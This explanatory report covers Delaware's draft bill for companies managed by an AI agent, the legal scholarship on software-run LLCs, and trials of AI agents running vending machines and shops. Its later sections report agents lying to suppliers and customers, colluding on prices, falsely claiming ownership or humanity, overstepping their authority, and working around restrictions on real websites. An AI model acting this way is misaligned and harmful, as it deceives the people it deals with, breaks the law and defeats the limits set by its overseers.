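# Delaware's proposal for companies run by an AI agent

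## What Delaware has proposed, and the company law behind it

On 1 November 2026 the technology site TechRadar published Cawley's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (2026), a news report on Delaware's plan for businesses that artificial intelligence would run and that would need only one human. Delaware officials have proposed a new kind of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AI agent, which is software that makes decisions and takes actions toward set goals without routine human supervision, would manage it day to day. Each AIC would have exactly one owner, either a person or another company, and that owner would generally not have to pay the AIC's debts. Approved applicants could form AICs for a limited time and test them in the Delaware market under a state committee's supervision.

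The proposal is a 36-page draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It lists no sponsor and has no bill number. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that nobody had yet introduced it in the General Assembly, the state's legislature. Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, had reported in June that introduction was likely in 2027. Because the draft includes a new tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

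Under the draft bill, an AI agent would run an AIC, but the future owner would set it up by filing a short certificate with the Secretary of State, who keeps Delaware's register of companies. TechRadar's headline is slightly wrong about who sets up the company.

### What a company is in law

A legal entity is anything the law treats as having its own rights and duties, such as a human being or a company. A company can, in its own name, own a building, sign a lease, borrow money, employ people, and sue a customer or be sued by one. It can also outlast its founders. If the owner of a bakery company dies, the company still holds the lease and owes the rent.

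Under Delaware's draft bill, the legal entity is the company, called an AIC, and not the AI agent that runs it. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), which presented the plan in *Fortune*, has a title that could give the impression that the software itself would become a legal entity. The AIC is distinct from its owner, can sue and be sued, and may do whatever is necessary or convenient for the business described in its public statement of purpose. The AI agent gets no property and no right to sue. If an AI agent ran a bakery through an AIC, the AIC would own the ovens, and a customer with food poisoning would sue the AIC. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that "anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company". The only lawful business the draft rules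 out is banking.

Most sizable American companies are either corporations or limited liability companies (LLCs). Shareholders own a corporation and elect its board of directors, which makes the major decisions and appoints officers, such as a chief executive, to do the daily work. Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be human. Directors owe the corporation fiduciary duties, meaning they must act with care and put its interests ahead of their own. Statute and a long line of court decisions fix much of this structure, which suits a business with thousands of owners who have never met.

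An LLC has a looser structure and needs no board. Its owners, called members, can run the business themselves or appoint a manager, who may be one of them, an outsider or another company. A contract among the members, the operating agreement, sets out who decides what and who gets the profits, and Delaware law gives them very wide freedom in writing it. One person can own an entire LLC.

The AIC is closely modelled on the LLC. It has a member, a manager and an operating agreement, but no board. Unlike an LLC, which may have any number of members, an AIC may have only one, and its manager must be an AI agent. The draft bill also gives the member less freedom in writing the operating agreement. For instance, the agreement could not override the clause that puts an AI agent in charge.

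### What an AI agent does that a chatbot does not

Sunita Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Delaware, told Spotlight Delaware that an AI agent is the "doer", while generative AI answers questions. Suppose the owner of the bakery asks a chatbot which mill sells the cheapest flour. The chatbot writes a reply, but somebody still has to read it and place an order. An AI agent with the goal of keeping the bakery supplied with flour would check the stock records, write to several mills for prices, choose one, order, pay, and repeat the process the following week.

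Many AI agents consist of a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, running in a loop. The surrounding program gives the model a goal and a description of the current situation. The model produces a next step, such as an email or a payment, and other software carries it out. The result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model reaches the goal or something stops it. An agent may already have acted on a mistake by the time anyone looks, whereas a chatbot's mistake is a wrong sentence that a human may catch. Kevin Bhimani, a software engineer on Chandrasekaran's team, gave examples of agents' mistakes that ranged from emailing the wrong person to deleting a whole database.

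The definition in the draft bill covers a software system that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts to implement "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". The word "predetermined" implies that someone other than the software sets the goals, and "routine" allows for a human who checks in now and then. The definition does not mention language models or learning, and it does not build on the separate definition of artificial intelligence elsewhere in the draft. Read literally, it might therefore cover a simple script that reorders flour whenever stock falls below ten sacks, though the state committee that admits applicants would probably have no interest in such a script.

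### How a manager's acts bind the company

A company cannot sign a contract itself, so someone has to sign for it. The law of agency determines when that signature binds the company. In this branch of law, an "agent" is someone who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. What the agent does within their authority counts as the principal's own act. When a bakery's human manager orders $3,000 of flour, the bakery company owes the money, not the manager or the owner.

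A company may give its manager authority expressly, or the authority may follow from the job. It may also be only apparent. Suppose the owner has told the manager never to spend more than $1,000 at once, but the mill does not know this, and bakery managers commonly place $3,000 orders. A court would usually hold the company to the manager's order, because the company put the manager in a position where the mill could reasonably rely on the manager's word. The company can then take the matter up with its manager. Agency law also generally makes an employer liable for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work.

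The computing and legal senses of "agent" are largely unrelated. Courts have ordinarily treated a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, like a vending machine, and not as that person's legal agent. The draft bill would make the AI agent that manages an AIC its legal agent, by stating that the manager "is an agent of the AIC". The software's flour order would then bind the AIC just as a human manager's order binds a bakery. The owner would not be an agent of the AIC merely by owning it.

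That still leaves the question of how much authority a particular AI agent has. The Innovation Attorney, a newsletter by a lawyer with three decades of experience in drafting Delaware operating agreements, reports that disputes over authority depend on the internal document that delegates it, and that the writer has never seen one depend on the certificate that a company files with the state. This is one practitioner's experience, but it fits how little the certificate contains. An AIC's certificate would give some names and addresses, a statement that an AI agent manages the company, and the statement of purpose, and the draft bill forbids adding anything else. A mill that looked up the bakery would learn that software runs it and that it bakes bread, but not whether the software may spend $1,000 or $100,000.

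### Limited liability, and when owners pay after all

A company's owner ordinarily does not owe the company's debts. This is called limited liability, and it is the main reason people form companies. Suppose a baker puts $20,000 into an LLC and the business fails, owing $80,000 to its landlord, its bank and the flour mill. Its ovens and remaining cash are worth $30,000. The creditors divide the $30,000 and lose the other $50,000. The baker loses the $20,000 but keeps a house and a savings account, which the creditors cannot take. Without a company, the baker would personally owe the missing $50,000.

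The usual defence of this rule is that it lets people take business risks, and invest in firms they do not run, without staking everything they own. The creditors in the example could also have protected themselves to some extent. The bank could have demanded the baker's personal guarantee, as banks often do with small firms, and the mill could have insisted on payment in advance. A cyclist knocked down by the bakery's delivery van has no such chance, because the cyclist is a third party, someone affected by the company who never chose to deal with it. Limited liability applies to the cyclist's claim too, so if the company has neither money nor insurance, the cyclist may go unpaid.

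Limited liability protects owners from the company's debts, but not from liability for their own actions. If the baker was driving the van, the cyclist can sue the baker personally. In a small firm, where the owner does much of the work, this gives injured people a second source of payment. When software runs the company, there may be no person who caused the injury, and so no second source of payment.

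Courts can also set limited liability aside, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Delaware courts do this reluctantly. They consider whether the company had enough capital for its business, whether it was solvent, whether it kept proper records and observed the formalities, whether the owner drained its funds, and whether it was only a front for the owner. One of these factors alone is normally not enough, and the court also looks for fraud or a similar injustice in the way the owner used the company. If the baker had moved $40,000 of the business's takings into a personal account, knowing that the business could not pay its bills, and had kept no record of the transfers, a court might well order the baker to pay the creditors.

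Judges weigh all this together after the event, so neither owners nor creditors can be sure of the outcome in advance. The draft bill would give the owner of an AIC a firmer rule, based largely on a written test of whether the company holds enough money, with exceptions for such things as fraud. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC is "like any limited liability company", formed so that its owners are not automatically liable for its debts. The comparison is fair as to purpose, but it is less reassuring about the cyclist, because the ordinary LLC developed when a human being had nearly always done the thing that caused the harm.

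### Testing under supervision

Delaware's officials propose to offer the AIC at first only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised and temporary programme in which firms test something new with some rules waived. Firms get relief from rules that legislators wrote before their products existed, and the regulator can watch the products in use on a small scale and stop the test. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known early sandbox in 2016, for financial firms, and Arizona followed in 2018 with the first one in a US state. Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, described an AI sandbox as a way to pilot AI tools "in a supervised environment". GovTech reported that Patrick Callahan, a member of the state's AI Commission, spoke of "a controlled environment for AI agents to be tested, observed and approved".

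Delaware's sandbox would create a new kind of firm as well as relax rules for it, whereas sandboxes usually only relax rules for existing kinds. The new kind of firm may matter more than the waivers. Callahan and Allan Kyle, another member of the state's AI committee, told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which regulations applicants would want to escape. Zeberkiewicz named the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield as a different incentive for joining. The sandbox would therefore test a new form of limited liability more than a set of exemptions. A short test with few companies is better at revealing common faults than rare ones, but an owner's protection from debts matters most when something rare and expensive goes wrong.

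### Why a change in Delaware matters elsewhere

Delaware has about a million residents and nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, according to Quinn, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Most of these businesses operate elsewhere. Founders in the United States can form a company in any state, and many choose Delaware for its flexible statutes and its Court of Chancery, a specialist court where experienced judges decide company disputes without a jury. The state benefits from this because company taxes and fees bring in about a third of its revenue.

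The choice has effects well beyond Delaware because of the internal affairs doctrine. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal affairs, such as who may run it and what its managers owe its owners. A Texas court hearing a dispute between the directors and shareholders of a Delaware corporation will apply Delaware law. The draft bill applies the same rule to the AIC and extends it to the question outsiders care about most, so Delaware law would also govern whether the owner has to pay the AIC's debts.

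During the test, participants would get limited access to the market in Delaware, although the supervising committee could make agreements with regulators elsewhere that let them operate more widely. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, told the AI Commission in June that officials hope to make the AIC part of Delaware's permanent law if the AI agents prove useful and responsible, Spotlight Delaware reported. The AIC would then become a permanent option alongside the corporation and the LLC in the state where most of the country's largest companies are incorporated.

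## Before 2025: could software already run a company?

Twelve years before Delaware's draft bill, Florida State University law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law might already let software run a company, even one with no owner. An LLC is already a legal entity, and its operating agreement can settle almost any question about how it makes decisions. If the agreement committed the LLC to do whatever a program decided, the program could in effect buy property, make contracts and sue through the LLC, without having legal rights of its own.

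Bitcoin prompted the essay, because it let a program receive and spend money without a bank account in somebody's name. Bayern imagined a network of vending machines whose software would pay people to install and refill the machines once it had checked their work. Software alone could not own the machines or take a supplier to court, so Bayern proposed putting it inside an LLC.

### Four steps to a company without an owner

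*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out the construction in four steps, relying mainly on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute the Uniform Law Commission wrote for states to adopt. More than twenty states have based their LLC laws on it, according to Bayern's shorter version for the University of Oxford's law blog (2019). Delaware has its own LLC statute.

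1. A founder files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member. Nobody now disputes that an LLC can have a single member, although lawyers once regarded one-person companies as the product of a loophole.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as the software determines. Section 110 of the uniform act lets the agreement govern the company's activities and how it conducts them.
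3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment that the software runs on and any intellectual property in it. Section 402 recognises that people can transfer property to an LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members. Under section 701(a)(3), an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But section 110 also lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. Bayern concluded that the agreement could replace the 90 days with an unlimited period.

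The second step drew one technical objection. Work by Bayern's colleague Lauren Scholz suggested that an agreement to act on whatever the software outputs may be too vague for a court to enforce. Bayern answered that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that a founder could make the agreement as precise as necessary.

The fourth step matters most. The law allows a gap in membership for ordinary reasons. Suppose an LLC holds a family's assets, the surviving parent dies, and the children have thirty days to decide whether to take over. The company has no members during that time, and dissolving it would help nobody. Virginia also lets an LLC start without members, with no default time limit. Lawyers use such rules to form "shelf" companies, which they keep until a client needs one.

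All these rules seem to be written for a company that will eventually gain a member, whereas Bayern's founder would make sure that it never did. Bayern conceded in 2014 that the missing entry on the list might be an oversight. The uniform act drafters' 2013 comment on section 701 gives his argument some support. It describes the section's rules as defaults, which an agreement can change, apart from those on dissolution by a court or the state.

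The resulting company would still have to obey the law. Customers could sue it and the state could dissolve it. If nobody answered a lawsuit, the court would rule for the other side, so Bayern suggested that the founder hire a lawyer in advance whose only power would be to defend the company in court.

### Versions that keep members on paper

A founder who distrusted the fourth step could avoid it by forming two LLCs. The founder would give both an operating agreement that defers to the software, make each LLC a member of the other, and then leave both. Each LLC would still have a member, so the 90-day rule would never apply, but no human would own either. Unlike corporation statutes, LLC statutes typically don't restrict voting through this kind of circular ownership.

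Another version keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagined a founder paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any new business decision or amendment. The founder then pays 20 of them to promise always to vote no. At most 980 could ever vote yes, so the software's instructions would stay in force. In practice, four sympathetic people would be enough if changes needed their unanimous consent and they had contracted not to interfere. Keeping the founder as sole member is a much weaker arrangement, because the founder could ordinarily rewrite the agreement at any time and take the profits.

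### Would a court allow it?

Matthew Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) made the fullest case against the construction. As Bayern recounts it, Scherer relied partly on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so he reasoned that a company without members stops being an LLC. LLC statutes are also written throughout on the assumption that members or managers are in charge, and New York's refers to a manager as "him or her". His broader objection was that the result is absurd, and that courts would not read a statute literally if that produced companies with no people in them.

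Bayern replied that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that a separate section of the statute describes when an LLC can continue without members. That section allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement sets. The pronoun is weak evidence, since companies have managed other companies for decades.

As for absurdity, Bayern asked how the matter would reach a judge. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that the robot's company owns it and sue. Bayern could not see whom the purchase had wronged, or who should get the house if the court dissolved the company.

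Bayern is more convincing about definitions. The house example is less persuasive, because a court could leave completed sales alone and still order the company to wind up. Bayern also pointed out that a dissolved LLC continues to exist, sometimes for years, while someone settles its affairs, but that would be little use to a founder who wanted the business to keep trading. A judge could also reasonably read "such other period" as allowing a longer wait for a new member, but not an indefinite one. Scherer observed that nobody had yet combined a memberless company with control by software, so both scholars were predicting what courts would do.

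Some states' statutes make the prediction easier. Nevada's requires an LLC to have at least one member at all times once it starts business, subject to an exception elsewhere in the statute (FindLaw, *Nevada Revised Statutes § 86.151*). But Bayern needed only one state whose law allowed his approach, because courts in other states would follow that state's law under the internal affairs doctrine.

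### A warning about competition between states

This last point worried Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki used the term "algorithmic entity" for a legal entity in which software makes the decisions without human participation. LoPucki doubted that LLCs could lawfully remain without members but thought the pair of LLCs that own each other would probably work in all or nearly all states.

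Bayern had argued that such companies would add little danger, because a program can already do as much with the help of one willing person. LoPucki answered that the person is a safeguard. Almost anyone in control of a company would refuse to do some things, and the police can threaten that person with prison. Software can't be imprisoned, and its makers may not have given it any sympathy for the people it harms. A company would also give a criminal program a lawful identity. A program that extorts bitcoin cannot rent an office or open a bank account on its own, but it could do both through an LLC.

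Software is also easy to copy into new companies. LoPucki imagined ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 percent chance of banning algorithmic entities. If a program had a copy in each, one copy would survive on average. If the ten decided independently, the chance that at least one would not impose a ban is about 65 percent.

LoPucki thought such bans were unlikely anyway, because states and countries compete for the fees they earn by registering companies, which may do all their work elsewhere. LoPucki calculated that filing fees and company taxes supplied 27 percent of Delaware's budget in 2004. In LoPucki's account, competing to offer terms that founders like pushes governments towards less regulation, and a state that held out would lose business to the others. Most states did not ask who owned the companies they registered, so they could not have told which ones were controlled by software.

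LoPucki's argument about competition was stronger than his evidence that algorithmic entities were close. He based the claim that software could run a profitable business largely on commentators' opinions and on programs that had beaten people at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Delaware's draft only partly fits the argument about competition, because the state would offer founders a new kind of company but attach more conditions to it than to the LLC it resembles.

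### Gervais and Nay: give the software a company

Daniel Gervais and John Nay reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (*Science*, 2023). They argued that giving AI a legal form could reduce harmful behaviour, because people would have a target for legal action. Gervais is a law professor at Vanderbilt University. Nay, then a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, later helped to present the Delaware plan in *Fortune*.

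Gervais and Nay's version for general readers, Technical.ly's *AIs could soon run businesses*, explained how the memberless LLC made it possible for an AI to run a company. The legislators who allowed such companies were probably not thinking of AI, but an AI system could operate one. As Bayern had argued, one permissive state would be enough. Gervais and Nay treated the legal point as largely settled, despite Scherer's doubts.

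They recommended making AI agents follow existing law instead of writing a separate code for them. Developers would train the agents on statutes, court decisions and contracts, and lawyers would grade the agents' work. Developers would also build other AI systems to check that a company was complying. Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon* quotes their warning that people will lose chances to track the agents and prevent harm unless they "proactively wrap AI agents in legal entities".

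LoPucki thought a company would hide the software, while Gervais and Nay thought it would expose the software to the courts. An injured person who sues and wins damages will collect little if the company's account is empty, and an ownerless company has no owner who might add money. Gervais and Nay expected such companies to carry liability insurance because businesses commonly demand it of one another. That insurance could also protect strangers, but only if the company's business partners insisted on it.

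### How the argument fares in Delaware

Delaware requires corporate directors to be human, which seems to keep software from the top of a corporation. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a law review article, describes American law as generally requiring corporations to have human managers but allowing other kinds of firm to have a company as manager. The article recommends keeping this distinction and allowing AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations.

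Delaware requires directors to be human, but an experiment by LoPucki suggests that a corporation might not need directors. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts a board in charge "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the corporation's certificate. LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation with a certificate that abolished the board and named BA 230 LLC as manager, and Delaware's Secretary of State accepted the filing. That acceptance does not establish that the arrangement is valid, as a court ruling would. LoPucki had also appointed a company as manager, which is easier to defend than appointing a program.

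The same difficulty arises with LLCs. Delaware's LLC statute counts companies and other artificial entities as "persons", so one company can be a member or manager of another. A program is property, so it can't be either. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* makes a similar point about agency law, which requires both the principal and the agent to be persons. A founder would therefore have to appoint a human or a company as manager, or leave management to the members, and use the operating agreement to make them follow the software. Delaware's statute is well suited to this because its declared policy is to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract".

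Delaware law is less favourable to Bayern's fourth step. Its statute defines an LLC as having one or more members. A company that loses its last member dissolves unless a new member joins within 90 days, or within another period set by the operating agreement. This wording could lead to the same dispute as in New York. Two LLCs that own each other would be more likely to work, because each would have a member that the statute recognises.

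A founder willing to remain the owner would need none of this and could adopt an operating agreement requiring the company to follow a program's decisions. This is the existing arrangement closest to Delaware's proposed AIC.

### Laws for companies on a blockchain

By then, several states had changed their company law for businesses run entirely by computer code, as Reyes (2021) described. The changes were meant for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that pool money and make decisions through programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. These programs, called smart contracts, carry out fixed rules automatically. For example, one might release $5,000 to a supplier as soon as most members, who typically vote with digital tokens, have voted for the payment.

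In 2018, Vermont created a type of LLC that could use blockchain technology for its governance "in whole or in part", as Bayern noted. Wyoming's 2021 law treated a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) as a special kind of LLC and let its founders choose management by smart contract, but only if people could update the code. The law also dissolved any DAO that took no action for a year.

Both laws support Bayern's second step, since they gave legal effect to what a program did under a company's rules. Neither made the program a legal person or gave it a member's rights. Both dealt with code that applies rules chosen by the company's members, which is a simpler matter than an AI agent that works out for itself how to reach a goal.

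The forum post *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* asks whether AI systems could get further by holding the tokens themselves. They might then outvote the human members and elect another AI system as the company's administrator. The post calls this "legal personality by proxy" but acknowledges that no clear link yet exists between such voting rights and legal personality.

### What a new statute would add

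If Bayern was right, founders can already put software in charge of a company without telling anyone, because an operating agreement is normally a private document. Delaware's draft bill would then mainly add conditions, such as public disclosure, the test of the company's funds and the state committee's supervision. Founders who disliked these conditions could keep using an ordinary LLC unless legislators stopped that too, and LoPucki's account of competition between states suggests that stopping it in Delaware alone would achieve little.

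If Scherer was right, the bill would give founders a power they do not reliably have. This would matter most in large transactions. When a company sells its main assets, the buyer usually wants a letter from the seller's lawyers confirming that the seller properly approved the sale. Lawyers for a memberless LLC would have to base that letter on an untested reading of the dissolution rules, while lawyers for an AIC could cite a statute that puts the AI agent in charge and makes it the company's legal agent.

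The AIC would not provide the ownerless company that Bayern described, because it must have a member. Arbel (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a company that humans would own and AI systems would run, and argues that ownership would tie the AI systems' actions to an identifiable human. Arbel also predicts that AI systems in control of a company's money and computing power would share control only with others that had the same goals, so each A-corp would become a stable actor that responds to the threat of liability. That prediction is based on theory about incentives. The link to a human owner is more straightforward, but in Delaware's version the owner may be another company, so an injured person might have to trace several layers of ownership to find a human.

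## 2025 and 2026: what happened when AI agents ran real shops

When LoPucki warned in 2018 about companies controlled by software, he had little direct evidence that software could run a profitable business. Better evidence has come since 2025 from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems for safety. Together they put AI agents in charge of office vending machines, and in 2026 Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a shop with human employees. The agents have become much better at the work, but most of their businesses have lost money, and in all the longer trials humans stepped in when an agent ran into trouble.

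### A fridge in an office, spring 2025

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, in which an agent ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and used the company's messaging system to chat with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and also acted as the agent's wholesaler, without telling it.

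Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone requested a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also refused orders for sensitive items. But it was a poor trader. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. When an employee questioned the 25 percent staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

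At the end of March 2025, Claudius also reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to be human and promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal the next day, and Anthropic never established why this had happened.

Anthropic concluded that it would not have hired Claudius, but that better tools and models could fix many of its faults. Andon Labs was running other vending machines by then and had similar trouble with them. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. The agents handled small tasks well but planned badly and put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One offered customers credits at its happy-hour price, in effect borrowing from them on terrible terms.

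### Better tools and an AI chief executive, late 2025

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It also gave the agent customer records, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius still had to check with a human before buying anything. According to Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025), the business added machines in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

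Anthropic also appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the number of refunds tripled. Anthropic suspected that the shop had started making money despite its chief executive.

Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 federal law that bans such contracts. Gervais and Nay had suggested that AI systems check whether an AI-run company was obeying the law. The onion contract is only one case, but it suggests that a checker may add little if it runs on the same model as the manager.

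Claudius also had trouble with the limits of its authority. It had no authority to employ anyone, but after a report of shoplifting it tried to hire an employee as a security guard. It offered $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a large group had voted for a name proposed by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius then announced that Mihir was the new chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to reverse the appointment.

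Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try to exploit the system. The agent in their newsroom started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, Futurism reported. The reporters also talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Few shops face customers this determined, but an AIC's public certificate would state that an AI agent manages the company, so people looking for an easily persuaded manager could use it to find one.

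### A simulated year of trading

Trials in real shops are slow and differ from one another, so Andon Labs also built a simulation, Vending-Bench, that gives every new model the same task. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is how much money the agent has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

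A slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by the AI Engineer conference (2026), lists Vending-Bench 2 at about 2,000 turns and the other tests at 175 or fewer. Long tests matter because an agent that performs well for an hour may later lose track of a promise or repeat a mistake.

Scores have risen quickly. In early 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 finished the solo test with $3,591, Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. In an August contest between rival machines on the same simulated street, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure is not strictly comparable with the others because the contest had different conditions. Andon Labs, which designed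 the solo test, estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in it. Claude Opus 4.6 earned about 13 percent of that. The estimate does not come from people playing the game.

As the agents got better at making money, some also became less honest. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". It also agreed with a competitor on the price of bottled water. In June 2026, the newer Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor had quoted a lower price, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Claude Opus 4.8 had largely dropped such tactics, so behaviour has not worsened with every new model.

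In the August contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Real businesses that compete with each other commit a crime under American law if they agree on prices. An agent might behave differently with real customers than in a simulation, but a company whose manager pursued profit this way would need someone to watch for misconduct as well as losses.

### Andon Market: a shop with a lease and staff

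Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood in April 2026. It gave $100,000, a company card and internet access to Luna, an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna sees the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and telephone. The shop stocks books, candles, prints and games, and the books include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of advanced AI. The work is divided roughly as follows, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, blooloop's *Andon Market* and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

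| Area | What Luna does or did | What humans do or did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Designed the brand and commissioned a mural | Andon Labs signed the three-year lease |
| Stock | Chooses products, prices and suppliers | Attendants restock the shelves |
| Hiring | Advertised jobs, interviewed by phone and chose staff | Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees their pay |
| Customers | Sets the opening hours and takes orders by phone | Attendants greet customers and look after the shop |

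Luna also arranged the internet connection, security system and rubbish collection but struggled with some of the legal permits, according to the news digest *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna claimed to "own and operate" the shop and described people at Andon Labs as a board of advisers. The ownership claim was wrong, because Andon Labs set up the business, funded it and took on the lease. The staff and the landlord were therefore dealing with an ordinary company with human founders, not one whose only manager was software.

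KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported mistakes in the staff schedule and large, unnecessary orders in the first weeks. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a cheerful post in Luna's name on the shop's blog after 13 days, described growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club.

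Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona, which had similar trouble with orders. Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

### The employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

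Andon Market's best-documented management decision is the dismissal of an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, which sometimes left the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy when the shop opened but later lost track of it. For months, it gave the employee warnings and arranged more training but took no formal action. Staff at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. It then recommended dismissal. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, as Andon Labs announced in August 2026.

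Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview and may have been underqualified, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026). Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. He worried more about later models, which developers increasingly train to pursue goals ruthlessly.

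The employees have mostly found Luna easy to work for. One told Pirate Wires (2026), an online publication, that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". Felix, a clerk, told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the shop alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored instructions to check something in the back room because going would have left the sales floor unstaffed. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a stray coaster and asked him to pick it up. Felix still considered Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

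These accounts make it hard to credit Luna with everything that went well in the shop. The employees corrected or ignored bad instructions from Luna, so they did part of the managing. An AI-run company with no staff on the premises would not have that protection.

By mid-September, $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, according to a reporter for the news site SFGate quoted on Slashdot. Revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model alone. The reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and had to order a soda from Luna by telephone, although a clerk was standing at the counter. Luna first misheard the brand as a lollipop.

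The shop was still open in November, when Quinn used it to introduce Delaware's plan. Many new shops lose money in their first year, and Andon Labs did not open a similar shop under a human manager for comparison. But the shop's problems went beyond a slow start, because Luna had a good location and a free choice of what to sell, yet filled the shelves with things that few people wanted.

### Mistakes that reach outsiders

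Andon Labs bore most of the cost of Luna's mistakes, but agents with internet access can also cause trouble for people outside the business. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and the company's own daily use. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

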